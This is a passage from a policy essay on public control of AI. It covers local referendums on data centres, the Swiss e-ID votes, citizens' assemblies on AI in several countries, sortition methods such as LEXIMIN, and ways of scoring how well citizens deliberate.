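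The number of signatures required depended on which voters were counted. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* reports that 1,277 people had voted in Trenton's previous general election, and a tenth of that is 128. A tenth of the city's 8,197 registered voters would have been 820, more than twice what the petitioners had. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to hold the vote.

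Trenton voters passed the data center ban by 80% to 20%. It blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project, according to Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*. Its effect on work already under way is less clear. Nissley reported that it put another site's future in question, while Rogelberg expected it not to affect an Amazon campus under construction nearby. The council cannot repeal the ban, because only voters can change the charter. But the charter applies only inside the city, so another local authority could in principle allow building on the 600 acres.

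Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, approved an initiative that created a procedure rather than a ban. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre on the site of a closed General Motors plant. Opponents needed 3,915 signatures for the initiative and got 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative* (2026). The developer's proposal had collapsed by the time of the vote, but 62.82% approved the measure in the unofficial count.

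The city must now win a referendum before it allows any development on that site worth more than $450 million, whether a data centre or a car factory. Business groups argued that the site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup, and that companies will go where they do not have to win an election. They have a point, because a developer would have to spend heavily on plans before learning whether voters would accept them. Residents benefit because they can judge each project on its merits, whereas Trenton's voters have refused them all in advance.

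Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and, on the same day, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data centre a year earlier, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. They used the ballot both to withhold authorisation for future projects and to hold officials accountable for a past one.

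### The exception in Harwood

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected by 325 to 105 a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. The headline of Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, is somewhat misleading, because the measure concerned the approval process and would not have affected the data centre that the city had already approved. The mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the process would cost too much for a city of Harwood's size and could affect other businesses.

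Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, blamed the defeat partly on mailers that the local chamber of commerce helped to pay for. He also complained that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Losing campaigns often blame the wording, which seems unlikely to explain a three-to-one defeat. Still, a body with no stake in the result should write the summary.

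### Statewide votes

All 41 votes were local. By August 2026 only two statewide measures on data centres had been formally proposed, according to Ballotpedia (2026). One, in Ohio, would have amended the state constitution to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts.

In April, Ohio's Ballot Board let a proposed ban on big data centers go forward as a single measure. Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures required (WYSU, *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle*, 2026). The all-volunteer campaign had only about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures, spread across half of Ohio's counties. It missed the July deadline and now hopes to reach the ballot in 2027. That will take more signatures, because the requirement is a tenth of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and turnout in November broke records (Kasler, *2026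 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026).

Lack of popular support did not hold back the Ohio initiative. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, though the initiative would have made a ban permanent. In Maine, the legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and Maine towns then voted on their own restrictions.

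A statewide vote can also lead to rules for AI itself. In 2020, 56% of California voters approved Proposition 24, a privacy law more than 50 pages long. It created a state agency and required it to write rules for automated decisions, which the agency completed in 2025. Few voters are likely to have read the whole text. They approved a general aim and left the details to officials, much as a legislature does when it delegates power.

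### Why a data centre is easier to vote on than a model

Voters can see where a data centre will stand, and much of its noise, traffic and tax revenue will affect them. The developer also usually needs a particular permission that the council can refuse, so a yes or no vote leads to a definite result.

A rule for frontier models would have to settle several questions, such as which models it covers, what tests they must pass and who may stop a release, and each has many possible answers. A vote for one combination would not show whether people would have preferred another. The details could also be out of date within a year, so a testing law left unchanged for a decade, as Trenton's ban can be, would be nearly useless.

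British voters could tell ministers to seek an international ban on superintelligence, but could not make the United States or China sign it. A referendum is more useful for accepting or rejecting a finished treaty. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after Ireland obtained guarantees on subjects such as tax and neutrality. A vote at that stage gives the public real power, though a rejection can undo years of negotiation.

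### Switzerland's vote on electronic identity

Switzerland has shown that a whole country can vote on a technical law. In March 2021, 64% of voters rejected a plan for private companies to issue electronic identity cards. Parliament then wrote a new law under which the state issues the cards, using them is voluntary, and the data stay on the holder's phone. Opponents collected the 50,000 signatures needed to force another referendum. On 28 September 2025, voters approved the law by 50.4% to 49.6%, a margin of about 21,000 votes out of 2.7 million.

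The two votes improved the law, at least by the standards of people who distrusted private companies. Parliament drafted it, and voters could send back a version they disliked. The second vote gave the government all the legal authority it needed, but turnout was about half, so only about a quarter of the electorate had voted in favour. That is easier to accept for a card that nobody has to use than for superintelligence, because people who lost a vote on whether to build it could not opt out.

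### Can voters judge technical questions?

The best-known evidence for optimism comes from November 1988, when Californians voted on five complicated, competing measures to reform car insurance, some of them backed by the insurance industry. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, asking what they knew about the details of the measures and whether they knew which ones the industry supported. In the results, published in 1994, voters who knew few details but did know the industry's position voted much like the well-informed, while those who knew neither voted differently.

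Political scientists call this voting by cues. A driver who thinks insurers want higher premiums can learn a lot from knowing which measure insurers are funding. Lupia's survey covered one county and one set of measures, and found only that people with a good cue voted like better-informed voters, who may have been wrong.

The data centre votes suggest that voters knew what a yes or no vote meant. Limiting data centres required a yes vote in 27 contests and a no vote in 13. If many voters had been confused, or had simply rejected anything unfamiliar, the results in the two groups would not have matched so closely. This does not show that voters had weighed consequences such as lost tax revenue.

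Cues would help voters less on questions about AI models. AI companies backed opposite sides in the 2026 campaign, often with advertisements that didn't mention AI, so a voter who distrusts the industry cannot simply vote against it. Lupia's shortcut works only when voters can find out who is funding a campaign and what those funders want.

AI may also make cues easier to fake. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that generative AI removes three barriers that used to limit citizens' initiatives. A language model can draft a law without a team of lawyers, software can direct volunteers to the people most likely to sign, and a campaign can send each voter a different argument. He imagines a European country in 2029 that passes a mass deportation law with 58% of the vote after fake neighbours and a forged endorsement spread widely online. The forgery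 would be especially harmful to voters who rely on cues instead of the law's details.

This is a warning about what could happen, and the evidence so far is thin. The article cites the 2016 Brexit vote as an early case of similar dynamics, but that was years before today's generative AI. AI has also not made signatures easy to collect. Ohio's campaign fell short in 2026 even though its volunteers had access to far better AI tools than earlier campaigns did, and Janesville's succeeded with 12 signatures to spare. A well-funded campaign might do better, and could use AI for persuasion even if it still had to pay people to collect signatures.

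Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a mandatory waiting period between a measure qualifying for the ballot and the vote. The waiting period seems the most reliable of these. Altman acknowledges that some AI models can already erase or alter the digital watermarks that labels depend on. A few months of public debate would give opponents time to expose a forgery, whatever tool produced it.

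### Should there be a referendum on advanced AI?

Few people have proposed a referendum on AI in any detail. Sidley argues in a Daily Maverick column that when a system shapes billions of lives, the public has a legitimate claim on how it is governed. The column raises objections about China and underinformed voters but does not answer them. The principle is sound and supports some form of public control, but it does not show that a referendum is the best form. A vote in one country would also leave most of those billions without a say.

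A vote on whether to allow "AI" would be useless, because nobody would know what a yes or a no required. A ban on superintelligence is a better subject for a vote, because it raises a question of values on which people may still disagree after hearing the evidence, and Sobel's bill shows that someone can at least draft a definition. But the campaign would probably focus on whether such a system is possible, and voters have no reliable way to settle that when experts cannot.

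New Zealand's 2020 referendum on assisted dying is a good model for the question. The country's parliament had passed a detailed law in 2019 that could take effect only if voters approved it, and 65% did. Voters knew exactly what they were choosing, whereas the British voted in 2016 to leave the European Union without deciding what should replace membership. Parliament could do the same with a superintelligence ban, writing the definition, the penalties and an expiry date into an Act before asking voters whether to bring it into force. It could also ask a citizens' assembly to examine the subject first, as Ireland has done before some of its referendums.

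Referendums on AI would be difficult to time. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected the opening of a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the station never opened. An earlier vote would have saved the cost of building it, but a finished reactor can at least be left unused. Nobody could recall a released open-weight model, so the public would have to vote before the system existed. Britain's 2016 referendum took 13 months from the introduction of the bill to polling day, which is a long time in AI development.

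If campaigners for a ban lost the referendum, developers would claim public consent for building superintelligence, with better evidence for it than any general election has given them. But voters would have rejected only one particular ban, perhaps because they thought it unworkable or did not want Britain to act alone. A careful Act would specify in advance what a defeat meant, for example that existing safety rules would stay in force and that Parliament could return to the question.

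## How citizens' assemblies on AI work and what they have recommended

A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to study a question before answering it, and few referendum voters have that time. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines an assembly as a group, selected by lottery and broadly representative of a community, whose members learn about a subject, discuss it and agree on recommendations. Organisers often call smaller versions juries or panels. In a deliberative poll, which is similar, a random sample answers a questionnaire before and after studying a subject but usually doesn't write recommendations. At least five of these exercises since 2023 have dealt with AI.

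| Where and when | Members | Time | Subject | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 30 | 15 days online, 3 in person | AI for detecting and diagnosing disease | University of Wollongong, with a national research grant |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | The future of AI in Europe | Belgian foreign ministry |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | One afternoon online | How large platforms should use AI to keep information reliable | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
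| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | Online sessions and one weekend | AI in health care | IPPOSI, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Two weekends | AI in general | EPFL AI Center and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz |

### Who controls each step

The body that commissions an assembly usually sets its question. In Belgium, the foreign ministry ran the panel and chose AI as the theme, according to Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs. It asked members how they saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European institutions and companies should concentrate on for the next five years. Drawing on their observation of the sessions, Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that these questions took the development of AI for granted, so opposing it fell outside the panel's task. The Australian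 jury had a more open question. According to *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, its members considered under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so they could answer "none".

Next, the organisers need a list from which to invite people at random. Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The Belgian organisers drew theirs from a commercial database covering three million residents, in a country of nearly 12 million, so anyone missing from it could not be invited. Ireland did not invite people at random. The broadcaster RTÉ reported that any adult living in the country could apply, so the lottery chose only among applicants.

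Organisers then choose from the volunteers, using quotas for traits such as age and education. They also have to decide which traits count. The Swiss organisers included political orientation, for example, but the Belgian ones did not.

The organisers also choose the speakers who give evidence to members. Petit and Oleart counted more than 40 experts at the Belgian panel, mostly from universities, consulting and business, and saw no trade unions or critical digital rights groups. The suggested reading and viewing included a book by Microsoft's president and another by the head of Microsoft AI, alongside dystopian fiction such as *Black Mirror*. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers worried that members were too critical of AI early on and changed the mix of speakers in the last session to balance this.

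Belgium's EU Council presidency gives the organisers' account in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024). They began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications instead of a lecture, and speakers responded to whatever members had raised, so that members would set the direction. The organisers chose not to cover how AI works, reasoning that members' expertise was social and human. This approach reduces the first speaker's influence, but members can raise only what they have heard of, and 15 demonstrations of useful products also frame the subject.

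Facilitators run the discussions and decide who speaks next. At one Belgian session, a member pointed out that speakers on defence kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. Petit and Oleart report that a moderator interrupted the member and turned to someone else, although an expert briefly acknowledged the point later. In Taiwan, software developed at Stanford timed the speakers and prompted quieter ones. This removes that kind of interference, but whoever sets the agenda still controls what is discussed.

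Members usually draft recommendations in small groups, amend the text together and then vote. The outcome depends partly on the threshold for passing. In Ireland, jurors chose between "Love it", "Like it", "Live with it", "Lament it" and "Loathe it", and a recommendation passed if at least 80% picked one of the first three (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). With 24 jurors, five could block a proposal, while one that everybody merely tolerated would pass. A threshold this high favours recommendations that few members oppose and tends to exclude the contested choices on which politicians might most want guidance.

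The last step is writing the report. The Swiss and Belgian members approved their own text. A deliberative poll produces only figures, so in Taiwan a university team analysed the answers for the ministry, and officials wrote the published summary of what citizens wanted.

Some organisers appoint an outside committee to oversee these choices, as the Irish and Belgian organisers did. The committee helps most if it includes people likely to object to the host's framing.

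### Few people accept the invitation

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2 to 5%. Two of the three AI exercises that sent random invitations and published full figures had rates in or below that range.

| | Invitations | Volunteers or valid replies | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 7,000 letters | 177 (2.5%) | 40 |
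| Belgium | 16,200 letters | 1,170 (7.2%) | 60 |
| Taiwan | 200,000 text messages | 1,760 (0.9%) | 447 |

People who accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly differ from those who don't. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows this with data from a questionnaire that the Swiss organisers sent with the invitation. Of the 734 people who answered it, 44% had a university-level education and 11% placed themselves on the right of the political scale. Among the 177 who were also free and willing to attend for four days, the shares were 49% and 7%. Only about a tenth of those invited answered the questionnaire, so the gap between volunteers and the population is probably larger than these figures suggest.

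Quotas correct for some groups volunteering less often than others. A 40-person panel might have to include 19 to 21 women, for example, with similar limits for age, education and region. Volunteers then no longer have equal chances, because someone from a group that rarely volunteers is much more likely to get a seat. Flanigan and colleagues found that the methods then in use added people one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. These methods usually found a valid panel but did not control how likely each volunteer was to be on it.

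Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, searches for the lottery over valid panels that gives the least likely volunteer the highest possible chance of selection. If several lotteries tie, it raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on.

Suppose eight people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one younger and one older member. The volunteers are four younger graduates, two older graduates, one younger non-graduate and one older non-graduate. Only six panels satisfy the quotas. Four pair a younger graduate with the older non-graduate, and two pair an older graduate with the younger non-graduate.

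An organiser might reasonably fill the scarce group's seat first, by tossing a coin between the two non-graduates. The four younger graduates can compete for the other seat only if the older non-graduate wins, so each has a 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of selection. LEXIMIN raises that chance to 1/6 by drawing one of the six valid panels with equal probability.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance each, with the coin toss | Chance each, with LEXIMIN |
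|---|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 4 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Older graduates | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Younger non-graduate | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Older non-graduate | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

No lottery can raise the lowest chance above 1/6. Exactly one of the six graduates gets a seat, so their chances must add up to one, and if any of them had more than 1/6, another would have less. Treating the graduates alike leaves the two non-graduates with unequal chances.

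With hundreds of volunteers, there are too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no further panel helps. The resulting lottery is provably the fairest possible, and the algorithm draws one panel from it.

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on ten real pools against the method previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser. In nine of the ten, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance under the old method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. The old method disadvantaged people whose traits were all common among volunteers. Organisers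 can also hold the draw in public. For a Michigan panel, the researchers turned LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning number with lottery machines, so volunteers could work out their chances by counting the panels they were on.

The selection method is fair only to people who volunteered. It does not show whether the few non-graduates willing to spend several days discussing AI think like those who ignored the invitation. The usual quotas do not cover attitudes to technology either. The Swiss organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt unfamiliar with AI. Their questionnaire had asked about familiarity, so they could have set a quota for it.

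Taiwan's poll shows that a sample can be far from representative on traits the organisers do not control tightly. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, about 88% of participants had been to college. The organisers had planned for about 54% to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with the national workforce, but 93% did. The ministry also recruited some participants through technology and media companies.

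LEXIMIN has other weaknesses. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that volunteers who guess which traits are scarce can claim to have them, and may raise their own chance of selection to as high as 100%. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) explains that the lottery also uses few panels, so two volunteers may always appear together or never do. The paper's alternative gives every valid panel the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing groups at random until one satisfies every quota, but the algorithm is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real pools. It gives individual volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN does, although in the eight-person example the two methods would run the same lottery.

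### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

The EPFL AI Center, at the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such exercises, designed the process and ran the discussions, which took place on the weekends of 1 and 15 November.

The organisers gave each volunteer a selection probability adjusted to bring the group close to its targets, rather than using LEXIMIN. They then drew names and made further draws to replace people who dropped out. The group had 21 men and 19 women, from all the French-speaking cantons. The share with a university-level education fell to 37.5%, and 8% placed themselves on the political right, still below the figure in the survey. Eight members came from Jura, one of the smallest cantons, which the organisers put down to chance and refusals.

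On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion and heard Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explain how AI developed, how it works and what it consumes. They also met two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a technology policy group, then voted on which issues mattered most. This left eight clusters of issues, which they cut to five on the third day. Five groups each took one issue and set objectives for it. On the last day they drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and followed the organisers' edits to the text on a screen.

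Members addressed some proposals to society and others to politicians. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 in all, though the English version of the text prints 19. The requests to politicians were:

- The state's role: create a federal office for AI and new technologies, and provide lasting funding for AI research.
- Access and education: set up pools of experts to train and advise the public, and spend more on sport, arts and social activities.
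- Work: tax or levy providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and adapt unemployment insurance to help people change careers.
- Traceability: recognise a label certifying that a person made a work, and strengthen copyright protection.
- Responsible practice: legislate for an independent body to audit the ethics of AI products, and create a task force against cybercrime.

The proposals to society addressed similar topics. They included training funded by employers' associations and unions, local events that put human contact ahead of digital contact, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work.

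Some of these proposals could become a bill fairly quickly. Swiss officials know how to create a federal office, which needs a budget and a legal basis. Other proposals would need more work first. The proposal for a levy does not define a lasting job loss or set out how to prove that a particular provider caused it, and members had only one day to turn objectives into text.

The research proposal should be read with more caution. It recommends lasting funding for several institutions, including EPFL, and for Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. EPFL hosted the assembly, paid part of its cost and supplied its main speaker, whose first talk covered Swiss AI initiatives. Members may well have reached the same view anyway, since 57% of the survey's respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. In the exit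 survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can judge whether a host was polite and balanced more easily than whether an important viewpoint was missing. A host with money at stake would do better to let someone else give the introductory talk.

### Belgium, Ireland, Taiwan and Australia

The Belgian panel approved nine messages in April 2024, soon after EU negotiators agreed the AI Act. Its members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they suggested a robot tax as one way to pay for training. They wanted Europe to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that broke its rules. They also wanted the EU to lead on global agreements, perhaps starting with a group of willing countries, as the landmine treaty did. They insisted that humans remain responsible for decisions in war and medicine. Nearly everyone approved every message. One member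 abstained on the message about human control because he felt he hadn't been able to take much part in the debate.

Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that it lent public approval to policies that industry lobbying had already shaped. They cite the choice of speakers and the similarity between the result and existing EU policy on investment and competitiveness. Their detailed account of how the sessions ran is worth taking seriously. The similarity is weaker evidence, because members may have agreed with the policy, and nobody can rerun the panel with different speakers to check. Members also criticised the concentration of power in a few companies and described monopolies as a possible danger to democracy, views that industry lobbyists are unlikely to have wanted.

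Later in 2024 the Irish jury considered whether Ireland should increase the use of AI in health care. Jurors agreed on 19 recommendations over a weekend and added six in an online vote. According to the Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, the main ones call for a statutory regulator to license and monitor AI systems and penalise breaches, a separate commissioner to handle public complaints, and hospital contingency plans for AI failures. These recommendations are more precise than most of the Swiss proposals, probably because the jury had 12 weeks to consider a single sector.

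In Taiwan, participants met in 44 online groups on 23 March 2024. After discussion, 85.5% agreed the government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harmed the reliability of information, and 83.5% wanted it to suspend offending systems until they were reviewed and corrected. But 85.3% also thought platforms should bear the primary responsibility for reliable information, and 86.2% thought the government should, although only one of them can have primary responsibility. A questionnaire lets people support every option, even conflicting ones, whereas an assembly that has to draft a text must eventually choose.

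The Australian jury is the earliest of the five. According to the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?*, the Sortition Foundation recruited its members by random invitation, and they spent 18 days on the question and settled on ten issues. The National Health and Medical Research Council funded the jury, according to the university's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. A research council has less reason than a ministry or an AI institute to want a particular answer.

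### Stakeholder meetings, open consultations and company forums

Other events use similar language but choose their participants differently. In March 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public met for a day in Edinburgh. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls this a stakeholder assembly, because organisers brought in people with an interest or expertise in the subject. Participants called for a legal test of public benefit before companies could use Scottish health data, a requirement for new commercial data centres to set up trusts for local communities, and a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

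Such a meeting can be better informed than a group chosen by lot, and its recommendations are often more practical. But it cannot show what the public would think, because its members are not chosen to resemble the public. They may also gain from what they recommend. For example, the Edinburgh report recommended long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts.

California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the strongest support went to holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. The programme used no quotas to balance its participants, so the results reflect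 the views of residents who cared enough to take part.

AI companies have also sought public input. Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose *Navigating the Future of AI* covers the company's second forum on AI. An earlier Meta forum, on the metaverse, involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. That year OpenAI gave grants to ten teams designing ways for the public to have a say in how AI behaves.

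Some of these samples are better than a government's. Meta's forums, for example, used random samples in several countries, which few ministries could afford. But the companies still set the agenda, as Lazar and Pascal objected. They have mostly asked how a product should behave, such as what a chatbot may say, and seldom whether to build the next one or what should make them stop. The companies also decide whether to use the answers. A government may ignore a public assembly too, but voters can ask the minister to explain the decision.

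### Where the recommendations agree

The Belgian, Irish and Swiss groups all wanted people to keep control of important decisions. The Irish jurors held that AI in health care should always work alongside humans. The Swiss members described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how much AI systems may decide on their own. This agreement across countries and subjects is some evidence that the view is common, though hardly anyone opposes the principle. Each group left open what human control would require when a system works faster than a person can check.

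The assemblies also tended to ask for new public bodies instead of trusting companies to regulate themselves. Swiss participants wanted a federal office and an auditor, and Irish participants wanted a regulator and a commissioner. Taiwan's participants backed stricter criteria for an existing evaluation centre. Nearly every set of recommendations included education and some protection for artists. The Belgian panel favoured payment and licences for artists, while the Swiss favoured a right to refuse.

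Assemblies have differed over what to label. In Taiwan, nearly 90% wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated material, while the Swiss assembly proposed labelling what humans had made. If most text and images eventually come from AI, the Swiss approach may be more practical, since fewer items would need labels and the owners of human-made work would have a reason to apply for them. But it would do less than Taiwan's approach to expose fake videos in the near term.

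The Belgian and Swiss groups also differed in their views on the pace of AI development. The Belgians worried that rules and global agreements might slow Europe down and benefit other powers, and they wanted to balance such measures with speed. The Swiss thought AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics to keep up, and rejected a world in which people use it for everything. Petit and Oleart report that the Belgian organisers stressed that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China, which may explain some of the difference.

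### Very little on frontier AI

None of the five questions put to the assemblies mentioned frontier models, and the answers contain almost nothing about them. The Belgian proposals to force unlawful systems off the market and let the EU inspect training data would apply to frontier models. The recommendation closest to Britain's debate about testing came from Taiwan, where 87.9% of participants wanted the government's evaluation centre to check language models against standards for reliable information. Those checks would test accuracy, but would not detect whether a model could help with a cyberattack or evade its operators. None of the assemblies proposed capability thresholds, licences to train models, a power to halt releases or a ban on superintelligence.

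Despite this silence, many people are concerned. In the Swiss survey, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than the 59% who worried about job losses. About a fifth of the answers on priorities for Swiss policy were for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, over twice the share for protecting workers. Yet work became one of the assembly's five issues and uncontrollable AI did not. Members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about it, or found unemployment easier to discuss. It may also matter that none of the speakers named in the account of the process was there specifically to discuss catastrophic risk.

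Organisers may also have steered away from the subject without meaning to. The Belgian team avoided technical detail because it expected it to date quickly, which makes sense for a general vision but rules out most questions about frontier models. A government could not cite any of these assemblies as support for licensing frontier developers, or for leaving them alone. An assembly would have to be asked about such questions directly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast development should go.

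## How well citizens deliberate

Organisers of citizens' assemblies assume that people who have studied a question and discussed it with others give better answers than people who have not. Researchers can measure what participants learn and how their opinions change, and can score how they argue, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a recommendation is right.

### Opinions made up on the spot

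In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people's answers changed as if they were answering at random. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and answered only because an interviewer had asked. George Bishop and colleagues later asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

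Many people are in a similar position on AI. In an August 2025 survey of 1,202 American adults by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 22% said they had read or heard a little about recent developments in AI, and 9% said nothing at all. In the Swiss survey before the 2025 assembly, 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, according to the EPFL AI Center. Nearly all respondents still answered when asked how they felt about AI's effect on society, though 30% chose the neutral option. On the harder question of who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 27% said they did not know.

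Such answers also depend on the wording. In TrueDot's split-sample poll before the American midterms, two versions of a question about data centres gave results 24 percentage points apart.

Some opinion on AI is steadier. In 2024, 77% of Americans favoured government audits of AI programs already in use, and 78% did in a later survey, the University of Maryland reports. By February 2026 the figure was 74%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Random answers would have produced about 50%. But each survey questioned different people, so the figures do not show whether any one person would answer the same way twice. Respondents also read briefings before answering, which would tend to make their answers similar.

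### What researchers measure

Studies of deliberation look at five main things:

- Knowledge gain: whether people answer more factual questions correctly afterwards.
- Opinion change: how far the average rating of a proposal moves.
- Polarisation: whether opposing sides end up further apart, or a group that already leaned one way leans further.
- Equality of speaking: who talks, for how long, and whether others drift towards their views.
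- Quality of reasons: whether people justify what they want and respond to objections.

Opinion change alone does not show how well people deliberated. A good argument or pressure from others can change someone's mind, and a person who hears both sides and keeps the same view has also deliberated. Answers also change without any discussion, so the better studies give the same questionnaire twice to a control group that does not take part, and subtract its change from the participants' change. If participants' support for a proposal rises by 1.0 on a ten-point scale and the control group's rises by 0.4, researchers attribute 0.6 to the event.

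### Scoring an argument with the Discourse Quality Index

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 to score parliamentary debates against Habermas's ideas about how people should argue. Coders read a transcript, pick out each speech that makes a demand (a proposal about what should be done) and score it on seven items.

Suppose an assembly is discussing whether the government should test powerful AI models before release, partly to protect people from scams. Ben says: "Testing is a daft idea. Anyone who falls for a scam has only themselves to blame. The companies know their own models, so leave them to it."

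Chloe replies, "Ben has a point that the companies know their models best. But they earn more by releasing early, so they have a reason to overlook problems. Nobody can take a model back once it is out, so we have to catch mistakes before release. People who fall for scams are often careful. We would all be safer if the companies ran the tests while a government inspector watched."

| Item | Scale | Ben | Chloe |
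|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if someone cuts the speaker off, 1 if not | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason, 1 incomplete reason, 2 one complete reason, 3 two or more | 1 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 one group's interests, 1 neutral, 2 the common good or the worst off | 1 | 2 |
| Respect for the people the policy would help | 0 only negative remarks, 1 nothing negative, 2 something positive | 0 | 2 |
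| Respect for others' demands | 0 dismissive, 1 neutral, 2 positive | 0 | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignores them, 1 belittles them, 2 mentions them neutrally, 3 values them | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 sticks to a position, 1 suggests something for another occasion, 2 offers a compromise | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 15 |

Some of these scores depend on the coder's judgement. Ben gives a reason for trusting the companies but does not explain why their knowledge makes outside tests unnecessary, so he scores 1 for justification in the table. Another coder might give him 2.

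Chloe gets full marks even though one of her premises is wrong, since only open-weight models can't be recalled after release. The index measures how people argue and doesn't check their facts, which is a serious limitation on a technical subject. It also favours people who are used to arguing in meetings. A member who described how a relative lost their savings would score poorly, though the story might matter a great deal to the decision. Later versions added an item for storytelling.

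### America in One Room

In *The Crisis of Democracy and the Science of Deliberation* (*Science*, 2019), John Dryzek and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that ordinary people can deliberate well when organisers provide balanced information, expert testimony and facilitators, and that such discussion can counteract polarisation. The article is a short overview with no pooled effect sizes, and several of its authors had designed or championed events of this kind, so it is a good guide to what specialists believe but not an independent test.

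James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. They met in groups of about 13, discussed arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questionnaires but stayed at home.

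The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, with many Republicans at one end of the scale and many Democrats at the other. The two parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of these. On 20, they moved significantly closer, or to the same side, compared with the control group. The table shows some of the larger shifts.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
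|---|---|---|---|
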